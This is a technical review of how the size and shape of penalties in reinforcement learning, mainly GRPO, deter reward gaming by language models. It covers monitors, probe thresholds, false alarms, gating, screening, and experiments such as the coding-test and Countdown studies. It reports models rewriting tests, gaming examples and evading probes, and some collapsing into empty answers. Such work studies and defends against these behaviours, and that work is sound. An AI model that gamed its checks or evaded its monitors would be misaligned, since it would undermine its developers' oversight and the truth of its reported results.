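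Overman and Bayati's experiments with language models tested only frequent violations. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played the agent and the human in simulated tasks with email, payments and other tools. Without oversight, the risky steps led to harm 70% to 95% of the time. In all ten training runs, the agent learned to ask at 97.9% or more of these steps. In one task, which involves giving party guests access to a smart lock, the penalty is 40 for a mistake and 6 in total for asking and overseeing. On those figures alone, skipping oversight would yield a higher expected reward if the chance of harm were below 15%. At a 1% chance, the penalty for a mistake would have to exceed 600 to make oversight worthwhile.

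### Exact penalties

Optimisation theory gives a finite threshold for a different problem, in which the developer wants to keep an average below a limit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to maximise reward while their average cost stayed below a limit d. Their method, P3O, subtracts

κ × max(0, average cost − d),

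so the penalty is zero below the limit and rises in a straight line above it. They proved that a large enough finite κ gives the same solutions as a strict limit. How large depends on the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much extra reward the policy could earn per unit of extra cost. If there are several limits, κ has to match the largest multiplier. Their theorem allows κ to equal it, but breaking the limit can then earn exactly as much as respecting it, so κ should be strictly larger.

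This penalty acts on the average, so it avoids the all-or-nothing outcome of a constant penalty for each failure. A version for reward gaming would be zero until the monitor flagged more than, say, 1% of answers.

The shape of the penalty matters as much as its size. In the version of the coding task where the reward is proportional to the share of tests passed, suppose there are 100 tests, the model can't pass any honestly, and the monitor never errs. Gaming a share x of the tests earns 3x. A linear penalty, κx, removes the incentive once κ is above 3. A squared penalty, κx², is almost flat near zero, so a small amount of gaming still pays. The most profitable share is 1.5/κ, which is 5% when κ is 30 and 1% when κ is 150. If x could take any value, no finite κ would reduce this share to zero. In this example a κ above 300 does, but only because the model can't game less than one test.

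Zhang and colleagues point out that squared penalties with a finite coefficient don't give exactly the same solution as a strict limit. The same is true of logarithmic barriers, which grow to infinity as a policy approaches the boundary from the safe side. A score-scaled penalty could have a similar weakness if the monitor's score barely rises for mild gaming.

A developer doesn't know the multiplier in advance and may set κ higher than necessary, which can make training less accurate. P3O estimates its penalty from data that an earlier version of the policy produced, and the worst-case error from doing so grows in proportion to κ. A penalty that is exact in theory may also fail to enforce the limit exactly in practice. In one test, where a simulated agent collected apples and had to avoid bombs, the average cost ended at 0.51, slightly above the limit of 0.5.

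Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, object that P3O relies on large coefficients, which can amplify errors in the estimated gradients. They combine a squared penalty with a multiplier that adjusts during training. The squared penalty alone would leave a small violation because its slope is zero at the limit, but the multiplier provides the slope needed there. They prove that the combination has the same candidate solutions as the original problem.

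### Policies that keep some randomness

Under a sufficient penalty, the best policy normally never takes a bad action. But many training methods encourage exploration by adding α times the policy's entropy to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues showed in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) that with this bonus, no finite penalty makes the policy perfectly safe, because the best policy gives every action some probability. A large enough finite penalty can still push the probability of each unsafe action below any level above zero that the developer picks, and make the most likely action safe in every situation where safety is still possible.

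For a single choice between tampering and an honest attempt, with a monitor that never errs, keeping the probability of tampering down to δ takes a penalty of

P = h − a + α ln((1 − δ)/δ).

With the coding task's net gain of 1.95 and α = 1, the required penalty is about 6.5 for a δ of 1% and 15.8 for a δ of one in a million. With α = 0.1, the figures are about 2.4 and 3.3. Making tampering much rarer therefore takes a fairly small increase in the penalty, but any fixed penalty is too small if α is high enough. In the paper's grid world, where an agent has to get past a cliff, policies became less safe as α rose and safer as the penalty rose.

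Language models also give every possible answer some probability, so a penalty can make unsafe answers unlikely but not impossible. Even when a model's most likely answer is safe, it can still give an unsafe one, because developers usually sample answers at random. Overman and Bayati's lava test reached zero violations, but they measured this with the agent and the human each taking their most likely action at every step.

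### When no finite penalty is enough

These guarantees no longer hold when the quantities they depend on have no limit. If the payoff from gaming is unbounded, any constant penalty is too small for some payoff. If the delay before a penalty is unbounded and training discounts later rewards, any penalty can arrive too late to matter. Massiani and colleagues noted in *Safe Value Functions* that smooth mathematical models of physical systems often predict unbounded delays, although real systems tend to fail sooner. And if the model can find ways of gaming that have an arbitrarily small chance of being penalized, the penalty needed to discourage them grows without limit.

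Scaling the penalty with the payoff solves the problem of unbounded payoffs but not the problems of delay and rare detection. Suppose a gamed step collects h at once. The monitor catches it with probability q, and the training program subtracts mh after H more steps. The requirement that m be at least 1/q then becomes

m ≥ 1 / (qγ^H).

With q = 90% and γ = 0.99, the multiple must be at least 1.23 for a delay of 10 steps, 3.04 for 100 and 169 for 500. If q or γ^H can get arbitrarily close to zero, no finite multiple works at every payoff.

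Developers can often limit the payoff by capping the reward, and limit the delay by ending the episode after a fixed number of steps. A minimum detection rate is harder to guarantee because the model can evade the monitor.

### Unlimited punishment and limited liability

The economist James Mirrlees reached a more optimistic conclusion about rare detection in a 1975 paper on moral hazard. An employer can't see how hard employees work, only what they produce, which also depends on luck. Mirrlees showed that if luck follows a normal distribution and punishment has no upper limit, the employer can do almost as well as if effort were visible. The employer pays a constant wage but punishes extremely bad results very severely. Idle workers seldom produce results that bad, but diligent workers produce them far less often, and the ratio of the two probabilities grows without limit as the employer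 lowers the cut-off for punishment.

In the table, effort raises average output by one standard deviation, and being idle is worth 1 to the worker. The cut-off is measured in standard deviations below an idle worker's average output.

| Cut-off | Chance of punishment, idle | Chance of punishment, diligent | Punishment that deters | Average loss to a diligent worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 44 | 7.4 | 0.17 |
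| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 32,000 | 759 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1 billion | 3.5 million | 0.003 |

The same reasoning applies to a monitor's threshold. At the break-even penalty, false alarms cost an honest answer an average of

(h − a) / (q/f − 1).

This loss depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate, not on the difference between them. With the probe that Wong and colleagues tested, the penalty must be 4.0 at the lenient threshold, which reduces the average reward for honest work by 1.6. At the strict threshold, the penalty must be 16.0, but it reduces that average by only 0.13. A developer who could use any penalty would do better with the strict threshold, even though it catches only 13% of gaming.

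Mirrlees's argument requires evidence that can be as decisive as the employer likes. The 90% monitor can't provide such evidence because its errors are random. It flags gamed answers nine times as often as honest ones, and no cut-off improves that ratio.

The argument also fails under limited liability, the economists' term for a cap on what a person can lose. If the largest possible penalty is L, making gaming unprofitable requires

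q − f > (h − a) / L.

In the coding task, if the penalty is capped at 5, the gap between the two rates must be more than 0.39. This rules out the probe's strict threshold, where the gap is 0.12. The standard threshold is still usable, but its false alarms reduce the reward for honest work by about 0.45. GRPO also limits the effective penalty, however large the nominal one is, because it divides by the standard deviation.

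## Why can a training run not apply an unlimited penalty?

A developer can write a penalty of any size into the reward program. But a penalty of a million won't change the weights a million times as much as a penalty of 1, because several steps between the reward and the update limit its effect. Because of those steps, a penalty that is far too large also makes the model learn less from its honest answers.

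### How GRPO caps a penalty

Take a group of G answers to one problem. The monitor flags k of them, and the training program subtracts P from each of those. The group's mean reward falls by kP/G. Relative to the mean, each flagged answer therefore drops by

P − kP/G = P(G − k)/G,

and each unflagged answer rises by kP/G. Once P is much larger than the ordinary differences in reward, these shifts account for nearly all the spread in the group, and the standard deviation is close to

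P√(k(G − k)) / G.

GRPO divides by this number, so P cancels. As P grows, the advantage of a flagged answer tends to

−√((G − k)/k),

and the advantage of an unflagged answer tends to √(k/(G − k)). If the monitor flags one answer in sixteen, the limits are −3.87 and +0.26. If it flags eight in sixteen, they are −1 and +1.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) proved this for a single extreme reward in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. Some training programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. This makes the limit for one answer in sixteen −3.75, using the version of the formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026).

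As P grows, the advantages of all the unflagged answers approach the same value, whether or not they solved the problem. In the coding task, a solution earns 3.0 more than a failed attempt, but the difference in their advantages is 3.0 divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation grows with P, so the difference shrinks towards zero. The table shows this for the earlier group of eight (two tampered answers, two solutions and four honest failures) when the monitor flags both tampered answers.

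| Penalty | Tampered | Solved | Failed | Gap between solved and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 6 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 12 | −1.67 | +1.00 | +0.33 | 0.67 |
| 30 | −1.72 | +0.74 | +0.49 | 0.25 |
| 300 | −1.73 | +0.59 | +0.57 | 0.02 |

Raising the penalty from 12 to 300 makes the advantage of a tampered answer only 4% more negative, but it removes more than 96% of the difference in advantage between solving the problem and failing. At any penalty above 6, failed attempts have a positive advantage, so the update makes both failure and success more likely.

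Li and colleagues measured the loss of contrast in 5,000 saved groups of sixteen answers. When they changed one reward in each group by four times the standard deviation of all the rewards, only 14.5% of the contrast among the other fifteen answers remained. When they changed it by sixteen times, 3.6% remained. Both changes were very large for a single group, since rewards usually varied much less within a group than across all of them. In a coding group with a standard deviation of 1.5, a penalty would have to be about 42 to reduce the contrast as much as the smaller change did.

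Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small penalties. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) warns that when every attempt in a group fails, minor reward terms, such as a 0.1 penalty for an invalid action, can dominate the advantages. Suppose sixteen honest attempts all fail and earn 0.5, and the monitor flags one by mistake. The flagged attempt's advantage is −3.87 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 100.

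Training may apply a different penalty from the one the developer chose. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) rewards a model with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). For λ = 4.5, that is 82%. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved that GRPO changes this threshold when a model answers so rarely that a group of G responses contains at most one answer. The advantage of that answer is then √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is, so training favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, as if λ were 1.

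The cap applies to payoff-scaled penalties too. When one answer tampers and the rest of its group fails honestly, the monitor still has to catch tampering more than half the time, so no multiple can compensate for a detection rate of 40%. Scaling still helps when a fixed penalty is too small to offset the payoff. If tampering collects 35 and the other fifteen answers in a group of sixteen all earn 0.5, a fixed penalty of 3.0 leaves even a caught answer above the honest ones, with an advantage of +3.87. A penalty equal to the whole reward puts it below them at every payoff. In such a group, the penalty needs to grow with the payoff only enough to rank the caught answer below the honest ones.

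### Dropping the division

Some variants of GRPO subtract the group's mean but don't divide by its standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats this as the main difference between GRPO and one such variant, Dr. GRPO. Without that division, a penalty of 300 in the group of eight would give advantages of −223.5 for tampering, +76.5 for solutions and +73.5 for failures. The gap between solving and failing stays at 3.0, and the penalty has no upper limit.

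Some evidence suggests that removing the division preserves reward sizes that a developer chose deliberately. In *AlphaBet* (2026), researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, using scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme and its scores worsened, although it picked the right outcome about as often. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a benefit from removing the division when rewards were detailed and noisy, but no difference for maths problems marked right or wrong. Neither experiment tested penalties for gaming.

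Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, propose a third option, normalising the task reward and the penalty separately and then adding them with chosen weights. In the group of eight, the task reward alone gives advantages of +1 and −1, so the gap between solving and failing is twice the weight on the task reward. Their weights add up to 1, so raising the penalty's weight to 0.9 shrinks the gap to 0.2, but the developer can see this in advance, and it doesn't depend on how many answers the monitor flags. In their tests on a grid world, simulated driving and mathematics, models trained this way kept to the specified limits better than models trained with a combined reward. The penalty's effect still has a ceiling, because the penalty is itself normalised.

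### Clipping and noise

Even without the division, other limits in the training program usually cap the penalty. A reward clip replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. If the range is −5 to 5, a tampered answer that earned 3.5 can lose at most 8.5. An answer with one instance of tampering and an answer with five may both end up at −5, and then the update no longer favours the milder one.

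An advantage clip works the same way after normalisation. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, limited advantages to between −3 and 3. In a group of sixteen, this clip would change an advantage of −3.87 to −3. Their groups contained eight answers, and normalisation already keeps every advantage in a group that size between −2.65 and 2.65, so the clip could never take effect.

GRPO often makes several updates from the same set of answers, and another clip keeps these updates from going too far. It uses the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Li and colleagues explain that once this ratio falls below a floor, an answer with a negative advantage stops affecting the update. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) sets the floor at 0.9. A larger penalty may reach the floor sooner, but it can't push the probability down further until the model writes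 new answers.

Gradient clipping shrinks the whole update when it is longer than a set limit. If one huge penalty makes the update a hundred times the limit, clipping reduces every part of it to a hundredth, including the parts that come from other problems in the batch. By contrast, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards confines the damage to the group that contains the flagged answer.

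Some methods, including the older PPO, compare each answer with a learned estimate of the average reward instead of a group mean. Rare, heavy penalties make that average hard to estimate. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of honest answers at random and each flag subtracts 100 from the reward. Estimating the average honest reward in the coding task with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 10,000 answers, compared with about 200 without the penalty. Once the penalty accounts for most of the noise, doubling it quadruples the number of answers needed.

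### False alarms

A larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor is wrong. In a group of sixteen honest answers, six of which solve the problem, each solution has an advantage of +1.29. If the monitor flags one of these solutions by mistake, a penalty of 3.0 lowers its advantage to −0.67, the same as a failure's. A very large penalty lowers it to −3.87, which pushes the model away from the solution three times as hard as the original +1.29 would have pushed the model towards it.

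This problem gets worse as the penalty reduces tampering. While tampering is common, a group tends to contain several flagged answers, and each has a modest negative advantage. Once tampering is rare, a flagged answer is usually the only one in its group, so it has a large negative advantage. It is also more likely to be an honest answer flagged by mistake.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found that a few false alarms might be enough to make a penalty useless. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks and penalised it for breaking rules. In some runs an exact program detected the violations. In others the model judged its own actions; it found every violation, but 6% of the violations it reported were false alarms. Training with the exact program reduced violations to 0.38 per episode, compared with about 0.94 when the model was the judge. The self-judged runs also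 never completed the task. A frozen copy of the judge did no better, so Li and Shi attribute the failure to the false alarms rather than to changes in the judge during training.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. Each method had three runs, and one perfect run and two complete failures would produce the exact program's average success rate of 0.33 and standard deviation of 0.47. By the break-even formula, a judge this accurate should have been good enough. Either it made its mistakes on actions the task required, or something else limited those runs.

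### When doing nothing is safest

If a penalty can fall on honest attempts, a model can avoid it by attempting less. Under the rule in *Honesty over Accuracy*, raising λ from 1 to 100 raises the confidence a model needs before answering improves its expected score from 50% to 99%. An ideal decision-maker would still answer the questions it was sure of, but Che and colleagues proved that a model in training may not. If answering everything would lose points on average, and the model's decisions about different questions depend on shared weights, training it to decline hard questions can make it decline easy ones too.

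In one test, it took at most ten updates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop answering questions that it could still solve. The average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve looks like an improvement. Developers often add a KL term, which pulls the model back towards its starting point, but this pull weakens as the probability of answering approaches zero. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model eventually started answering again.

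Li and Shi tested the extreme case, a penalty with no reward for success. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to prove theorems in the proof checker Lean, using five training signals with three runs each. One signal was only a penalty for proof steps that produced errors. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, which is consistent with the model learning the simplest way to avoid errors, which is to attempt nothing. When credit for progress was added to the penalty, two runs collapsed and one reached perfect success. The three signals without a penalty kept working in every run.

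The sweep varied the kind of signal, not the size of the penalty, and errors in a proof are not reward gaming, so it doesn't show that a large penalty alongside a task reward has the same result. GRPO's saturation does connect the two cases. At a penalty of 300, the gap between solving and failing was 0.02, so the model was learning almost entirely from the penalty in that group. But the task reward keeps its full effect in groups where the monitor flags nothing, while a training run with only a penalty has no task reward to learn from.

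From these results Li and Shi derive four rules for penalties:

- Penalise a specific action that a program can check, and never a mere lack of progress.
- Keep the reward for success as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the permitted alternative.
- Make sure the model actually tries that alternative during training, with demonstrations if necessary, and that the check is hard to game.

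They also normalise the penalty separately from the task reward, as Girgis and colleagues do. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, this approach reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode over five runs. The model remained active, taking about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 when trained on success alone. It completed few tasks under either method (10% and 12%), so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the penalty would make a capable model less successful.

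### How large relative to the reward?

Krishnan and Evans concluded that the largest possible total penalty should be no more than half of a typical reward. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles, and rewarded it for resembling posts that had done well. Typical rewards were between 0.1 and 0.8. They added separate penalties for copying the prompt, writing the same post repeatedly, repeating phrases, using suspicious patterns and writing nothing, and one post could incur several at once. The model began echoing its prompt, then its system instructions, then other familiar text. They then cut the penalties by 60% to 75%.

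Their figures don't support the number. They give 0.85 both as the total penalty that caused the failure and as the total after it was cut from 2.8. If the second account is right, the repaired system broke the rule, because 0.85 is more than even the highest typical reward. They also varied the prompts and rewrote the system instructions during the same period, so those changes, rather than the smaller penalties, may have fixed the problem. They tested only one small model on one task and did not compare different ratios.

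The rule would also be a poor guide to deterring gaming. In the coding task, half the reward for a passing answer is 1.75, but the break-even penalty with a 90% monitor is 2.44, so a developer who followed the rule would leave tampering worthwhile. The rule makes more sense as a warning about faults common in ordinary work, such as repeated phrases, where several penalties can make every real attempt score worse than a safe, empty one.

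Zhang and Stadie had a similar problem with a penalty for badly formatted output. In one failed run, the penalty grew to between 11 and 99 times the size of the positive signals. The run began to degenerate at step 35 and stopped at step 63. Zhang and Stadie capped the ratio at 5, which is ten times the limit Krishnan and Evans suggest, though their cap applied to advantages rather than rewards. They also changed other parts of the design and named the penalty as only one of three causes. Both cases suggest that penalties on ordinary mistakes need a limit, but neither shows what it should be.

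### Withholding the reward instead

Gating withholds the task reward until the model complies, so no one has to choose the size of a penalty. Zhang and Stadie used it to train models that predict past events, such as share returns or court decisions, as if from an earlier cutoff date. A model that has memorized the outcomes can score well without predicting anything. Their models list the evidence for each prediction, and a language model checks for leaks, meaning evidence from after the cutoff.

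The gate applies to a whole group of answers. If any answer in the group leaks, each answer's reward is exp(−0.5n), where n is the number of leaks in that answer, plus small bonuses if it is clean. A clean answer gets about 1, an answer with one leak gets 0.61, and an answer with two gets 0.37. The accuracy of the prediction affects the reward only if no answer in the group leaks. Unlike in screening, the leaking answers still produce a signal against leaking.

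Zhang and Stadie argue that no ordinary penalty could do the same. If a policy's reward is its performance minus μ times its leaks, then for any finite μ, Δc extra leaks could still raise the reward if they improved performance by more than μΔc.

This argument conflicts with the theorems on sufficient finite penalties, and it fails for the scores in *TEMPO*, where performance is always between 0 and 1 and leaks come in whole numbers. One leak can raise performance by at most 1, and the penalty subtracts μ for it, so if the checker makes no errors, any μ above 1 makes every leak lower the total score. With a checker that catches 90% of leaking answers and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, a penalty above 1.25 per flagged answer is enough. The argument would hold if performance had no upper limit, or if a violation could be arbitrarily small and still bring a large gain.

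Their case for the gate rests on a different formula. If q is the violation rate (not the detection rate, as elsewhere), a group of G answers is free of leaks with probability

(1 − q)^G.

For G = 16, the chance that a group contains no violations is 0.44 at a violation rate of 5% and 0.03 at 20%. A policy that leaks often will therefore seldom earn anything for accuracy, and Zhang and Stadie conclude that no performance gain could make up for this when G is large. They used groups of 12 answers, more than half of which would still earn rewards for accuracy at a violation rate of 5%.

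They also assume that clean groups earn more on average than groups with a leak, which needn't be true. In a group of 12 with a single leak, the average reward is about 0.97 even before the bonuses, while their trained models' accuracy scores were between 0.63 and 0.80. On average reward alone, an occasional leak would be worthwhile. The gate can still work because GRPO compares answers only within a group, and the leaking answer scores lowest in its group. With one leak among twelve and the other answers about equal, the leaking answer's advantage is close to −3.32, which is what a penalty of any size would give it.

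With gating, the developer doesn't need to know the payoff or choose a multiple, because an answer with a detected leak gets no reward for its accuracy, however much the leak improved it. Forfeiture has the same advantage and the same weakness. If the checker misses a leak and the rest of the group is clean, the answer keeps everything it gained.

False alarms do more harm than under forfeiture because a single one withholds the task reward from the whole group. The same formula, with the false-positive rate in place of q, gives the share of honest groups that lose the reward. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, 56% of entirely honest groups of sixteen would lose the task reward.

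In training, the share of evidence that leaked fell on all three prediction tasks for both models, but it never reached zero. For share returns with the newer model, it fell from 12.7% to 2.4%. Zhang and Stadie compared the gate with instructions in the prompt, document retrieval and checks on finished answers, but not with a sufficiently large penalty. An early version of their system combined the two rewards, with a weight of 80% to 95% on avoiding leaks. That version failed. The model gave vague evidence with safe dates, and by step 200 more than 90% of its answers were too badly formatted to score. The failure was not caused by the model accepting leaks to improve its predictions.

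## What happens in experiments when the size and shape of a penalty are varied?

Three studies trained language models repeatedly, varying the size of the penalty for gamed answers. Wong and colleagues compared three penalty sizes in their coding task, and compared fixed penalties with score-scaled ones and with screening. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tried three fixed penalties on an arithmetic puzzle. *hacktrace* tried a score-scaled penalty at four weights on competition programming problems.

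In all of these comparisons, every successful gamed answer earned the same reward before the penalty, so the comparisons test the effect of the penalty's size, but not of scaling it with the payoff.

| | Wong and colleagues | Khalifa and colleagues | *hacktrace* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| Reward for successful gaming | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for an honest failure | 0.5 if the program compiles | 0 | 0 |
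| Penalties tried | 1.5, 3.0 and 6.0 | 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.5, 1, 2 and 10, times the monitor's score |
| Monitor | Probe or language-model judge | Exact check | Two kinds of probe |
| Runs per setting | 10 | Not reported | Usually 8 to 16 |

### How small a penalty can be

The arithmetic puzzle is the simplest case because its monitor makes no errors. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It returns one file with its answer and another with the test that checks the answer, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test, or changing the target to a number it can reach.

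Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which gamed the test. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning then raised the gaming rate above 96%. Penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 cut the reward for a gamed answer from 1 to 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. All three brought the gaming rate below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more.

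A gamed answer still earned more than a failed one in every case, so it may seem odd that the penalties worked. But the break-even condition compares gaming with the average honest attempt, not with a failure. If honest attempts succeed with probability s, they earn s on average, and gaming is unprofitable when

p > 1 − s.

The model solved about 78% of puzzles when Khalifa and colleagues removed the gamed solutions from the fine-tuning data. At that success rate, any penalty above 0.22 makes gaming unprofitable, so even the smallest one they tried would be just large enough. Larger penalties have an advantage early in training, when the success rate is lower. A penalty of 0.75 makes gaming unprofitable once honest attempts succeed more than 25% of the time, whereas a penalty of 0.25 requires a success rate above 75%.

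The average success rate again hides differences between individual puzzles. This experiment used groups of eight answers, and the table shows the advantage of a gamed answer when two of the eight are gamed and the other six are honest.

| Honest attempts that succeed | No penalty | p = 0.25 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of 6 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 3 of 6 | +0.77 | +0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
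| All 6 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

If the model can solve a puzzle every time, the smallest penalty discourages gaming as strongly as the largest. If it never solves the puzzle, gaming keeps the same large advantage under all three penalties, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference between them. Some of the remaining gaming probably came from puzzles the model never solved.

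A penalty of 1 would remove this advantage, because a gamed answer would earn no more than a failure. Khalifa and colleagues argue that this penalty is harder to apply because it requires checking whether every answer is correct, while smaller penalties only require detecting changes to the files. But in their puzzle, an answer that passes without tampering is correct, so detecting file changes would also be enough for a penalty of 1.

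They also tried forbidding tampering in the prompt. This suppressed gaming faster than the penalties did, but the share of puzzles the model really solved fell to zero with the stricter wording and to about 40% with the milder one. With the penalties, that share recovered and kept improving. They tested the penalties on only one model and don't report how many runs they did, so the differences between the three penalty sizes could be partly due to chance.

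Wong and colleagues set the penalty at 1.5, 3.0 or 6.0, against a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests. When tampering began to spread, the smallest penalty could not have deterred it even if the monitor had caught every case, because a tampered answer would still have earned 2.0, while an honest attempt earned about 1.55. In the experiments, light or infrequent penalties didn't reduce gaming at all. The model learned to tamper despite the penalties, without having to evade the monitor first.

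At a penalty of 3.0, most runs with either the standard probe or the Qwen judge still ended in gaming, meaning that gamed answers came to outnumber correct ones. The break-even penalties of 4.7 and 3.1 would suggest this result, since both are above 3.0. Heavier penalties and lower thresholds suppressed gaming more.

The penalty that failed in the coding task was 43% of the payoff, while the smallest penalty that worked on the puzzle was only 25%. Honest work succeeded much more often on the puzzle, so gaming had a smaller advantage for the penalty to offset.

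### Weights for a score-scaled penalty

In the main *hacktrace* experiment, the model had up to three attempts at each programming problem and saw the test results after each one. It couldn't edit the tests, but it could write a program that recognised the example inputs and printed the expected outputs. The prompt explicitly allowed this, so the experiment measures whether a penalty can discourage gaming that the instructions permit.

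Each run lasted 120 steps. At each step the model wrote eight answers to one problem, and it was periodically tested on 60 other problems. In some runs, a generation probe read the model's activations while it wrote the program. In others, a self-report probe read them after a follow-up question about whether the model had responded truthfully. Both probes gave scores between 0 and 1.

The next table covers the three weights tested on the same mix of problems. Some of the training problems had a deliberately wrong test that no honest program could pass. The figures are averages over the evaluations from step 20 to step 120.

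| Weight | Gamed share of passing programs, generation probe | Gamed share, self-report probe | Honest passes per attempt, generation probe | Honest passes, self-report probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

The break-even condition can be adapted to a score-scaled penalty by replacing the detection and false-positive rates with the average scores of gamed and honest answers. At a weight of 1, the generation probe gave gamed programs that passed an average score of 0.89. Honest programs scored 0.01 if they passed and 0.05 if they failed. Suppose 30% of honest attempts pass, which is close to the rate under the heaviest penalty. The weight then has to exceed

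0.7 / 0.85 ≈ 0.8

on ordinary problems. On problems with a wrong test, where honest attempts earn nothing, it has to exceed about 1.2. The self-report probe separated gamed from honest programs less well, so the corresponding figures are about 1.3 and 1.9.

On this estimate, a weight of 0.5 is too small for either probe and a weight of 10 is easily enough. A weight of 1 is close to the boundary, and the results there were intermediate. By step 120, the gamed share was 7.0% with the generation probe and 32.9% with the self-report probe, but results varied so much between runs that the difference between the probes over the whole period could be chance.

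One result doesn't fit the calculation, and the paper doesn't explain it. At a weight of 0.5, the generation probe penalized gamed programs more than the self-report probe did (0.44 against about 0.35), yet the model gamed more often with the generation probe.

The runs at a weight of 2 used only problems with correct tests, and their figures are less clear. With the generation probe, gaming made up 2.4% of passing programs in one table and 4.0% in another, which covers fewer runs. With the self-report probe, the figures in those tables are 15.5% and 2.8%, respectively. These figures don't show whether a weight of 2 is nearly as good as 10.

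### Fixed or score-scaled

A score-scaled penalty also falls on honest answers, so it can do more harm than the gaming. When Wong and colleagues used their probe to apply one with a maximum of 6.0, 40% of the runs collapsed, and the model wrote only incorrect answers.

The average penalty in those runs was close to 3.0 from the beginning, when almost all answers were honest, so the probe must have been giving answers an average score of about 0.5. At that score, a correct solution keeps 0.5 of its 3.5 reward, and a failed attempt that compiles ends up with −2.5. At a solve rate of 35%, honest attempts would average −1.45, while a trivial program with a score of 0.05 gets 0.2.

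The collapses followed this logic. In groups where the monitor penalised most answers, a few worthless answers escaped the penalty and scored above the honest failures, so training made worthless answers more common. In one run this happened suddenly, at about step 250, after the monitor had long been flagging answers that were nearly all honest. Only 12 of the 670 runs collapsed, and two of those collapses came from changing the task reward to give credit for each test passed.

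The size of the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because *hacktrace* used a maximum penalty of ten times the reward for passing and honest programs remained common. Its generation probe gave honest programs scores close to zero. Late in training, at a penalty weight of 10, honest programs that passed correct tests lost only 0.05 on average. The loss depends on the weight multiplied by the score, so a heavy penalty takes little from honest work if the monitor scores that work near zero.

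The penalty from the self-report probe averaged 1.99 for honest programs that passed, about twice the reward they had earned. Only 2.9% of those programs scored 0.5 or more on the probe, so a fixed penalty with a threshold of 0.5 would have penalized almost none of them.

One variant of the self-report penalty applied only to the part of the score above 0.5. Honest passes rose from 26.7% of attempts under the ordinary version to 34.8% under the variant, while the gamed share of passing programs was similar (3.8% and 4.9%). This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that the shape of a penalty matters. The variant also halved the largest possible deduction, from 10 to 5, though that was still far above the estimated break-even point.

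Some runs with the generation probe also stopped producing answers. In ten pairs of runs at a weight of 10, 26% of the final programs were empty at step 120 with the generation probe and 41% with the self-report probe. None were empty without a penalty. Two of the ten generation-probe runs produced most of that group's empty programs, so the 26% average represents neither a typical run nor a failed one.

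### Screening

Screening avoids these problems because a flagged answer has no effect on the update. In the coding task, though, it didn't reliably prevent gaming. Wong and colleagues found that screening removed the incentive to change the activations their probe read, but the model still learned kinds of tampering that the probe had missed from the start. Screening brought no benefit with language-model judges.

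Even screening with the true labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as gamed only if it both replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. A correct solution that replaced the tests kept its full reward of 3.5, so training could still reinforce replacing them. Failed attempts to tamper also stayed in the update.

A penalty pushes the model away from a gamed answer, which also discourages whatever that answer shares with other attempts to tamper. Screening discards the gamed answer, which only removes the encouragement to repeat it. For that reason, Wong and colleagues later paired screening with a monitor that flagged more answers to catch attempts as well as successes, though many of the flagged answers were honest. This also has a drawback, because each discarded answer leaves less data for the update.

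### The monitor's share of the reward

To compare setups on one scale, Wong and colleagues measured the ratio of the average penalty to the ordinary reward in the first 20 steps. They call this ratio monitor reward dominance. They varied it by changing the weight, lowering the monitor's threshold, and switching between fixed, score-scaled and screening designs.

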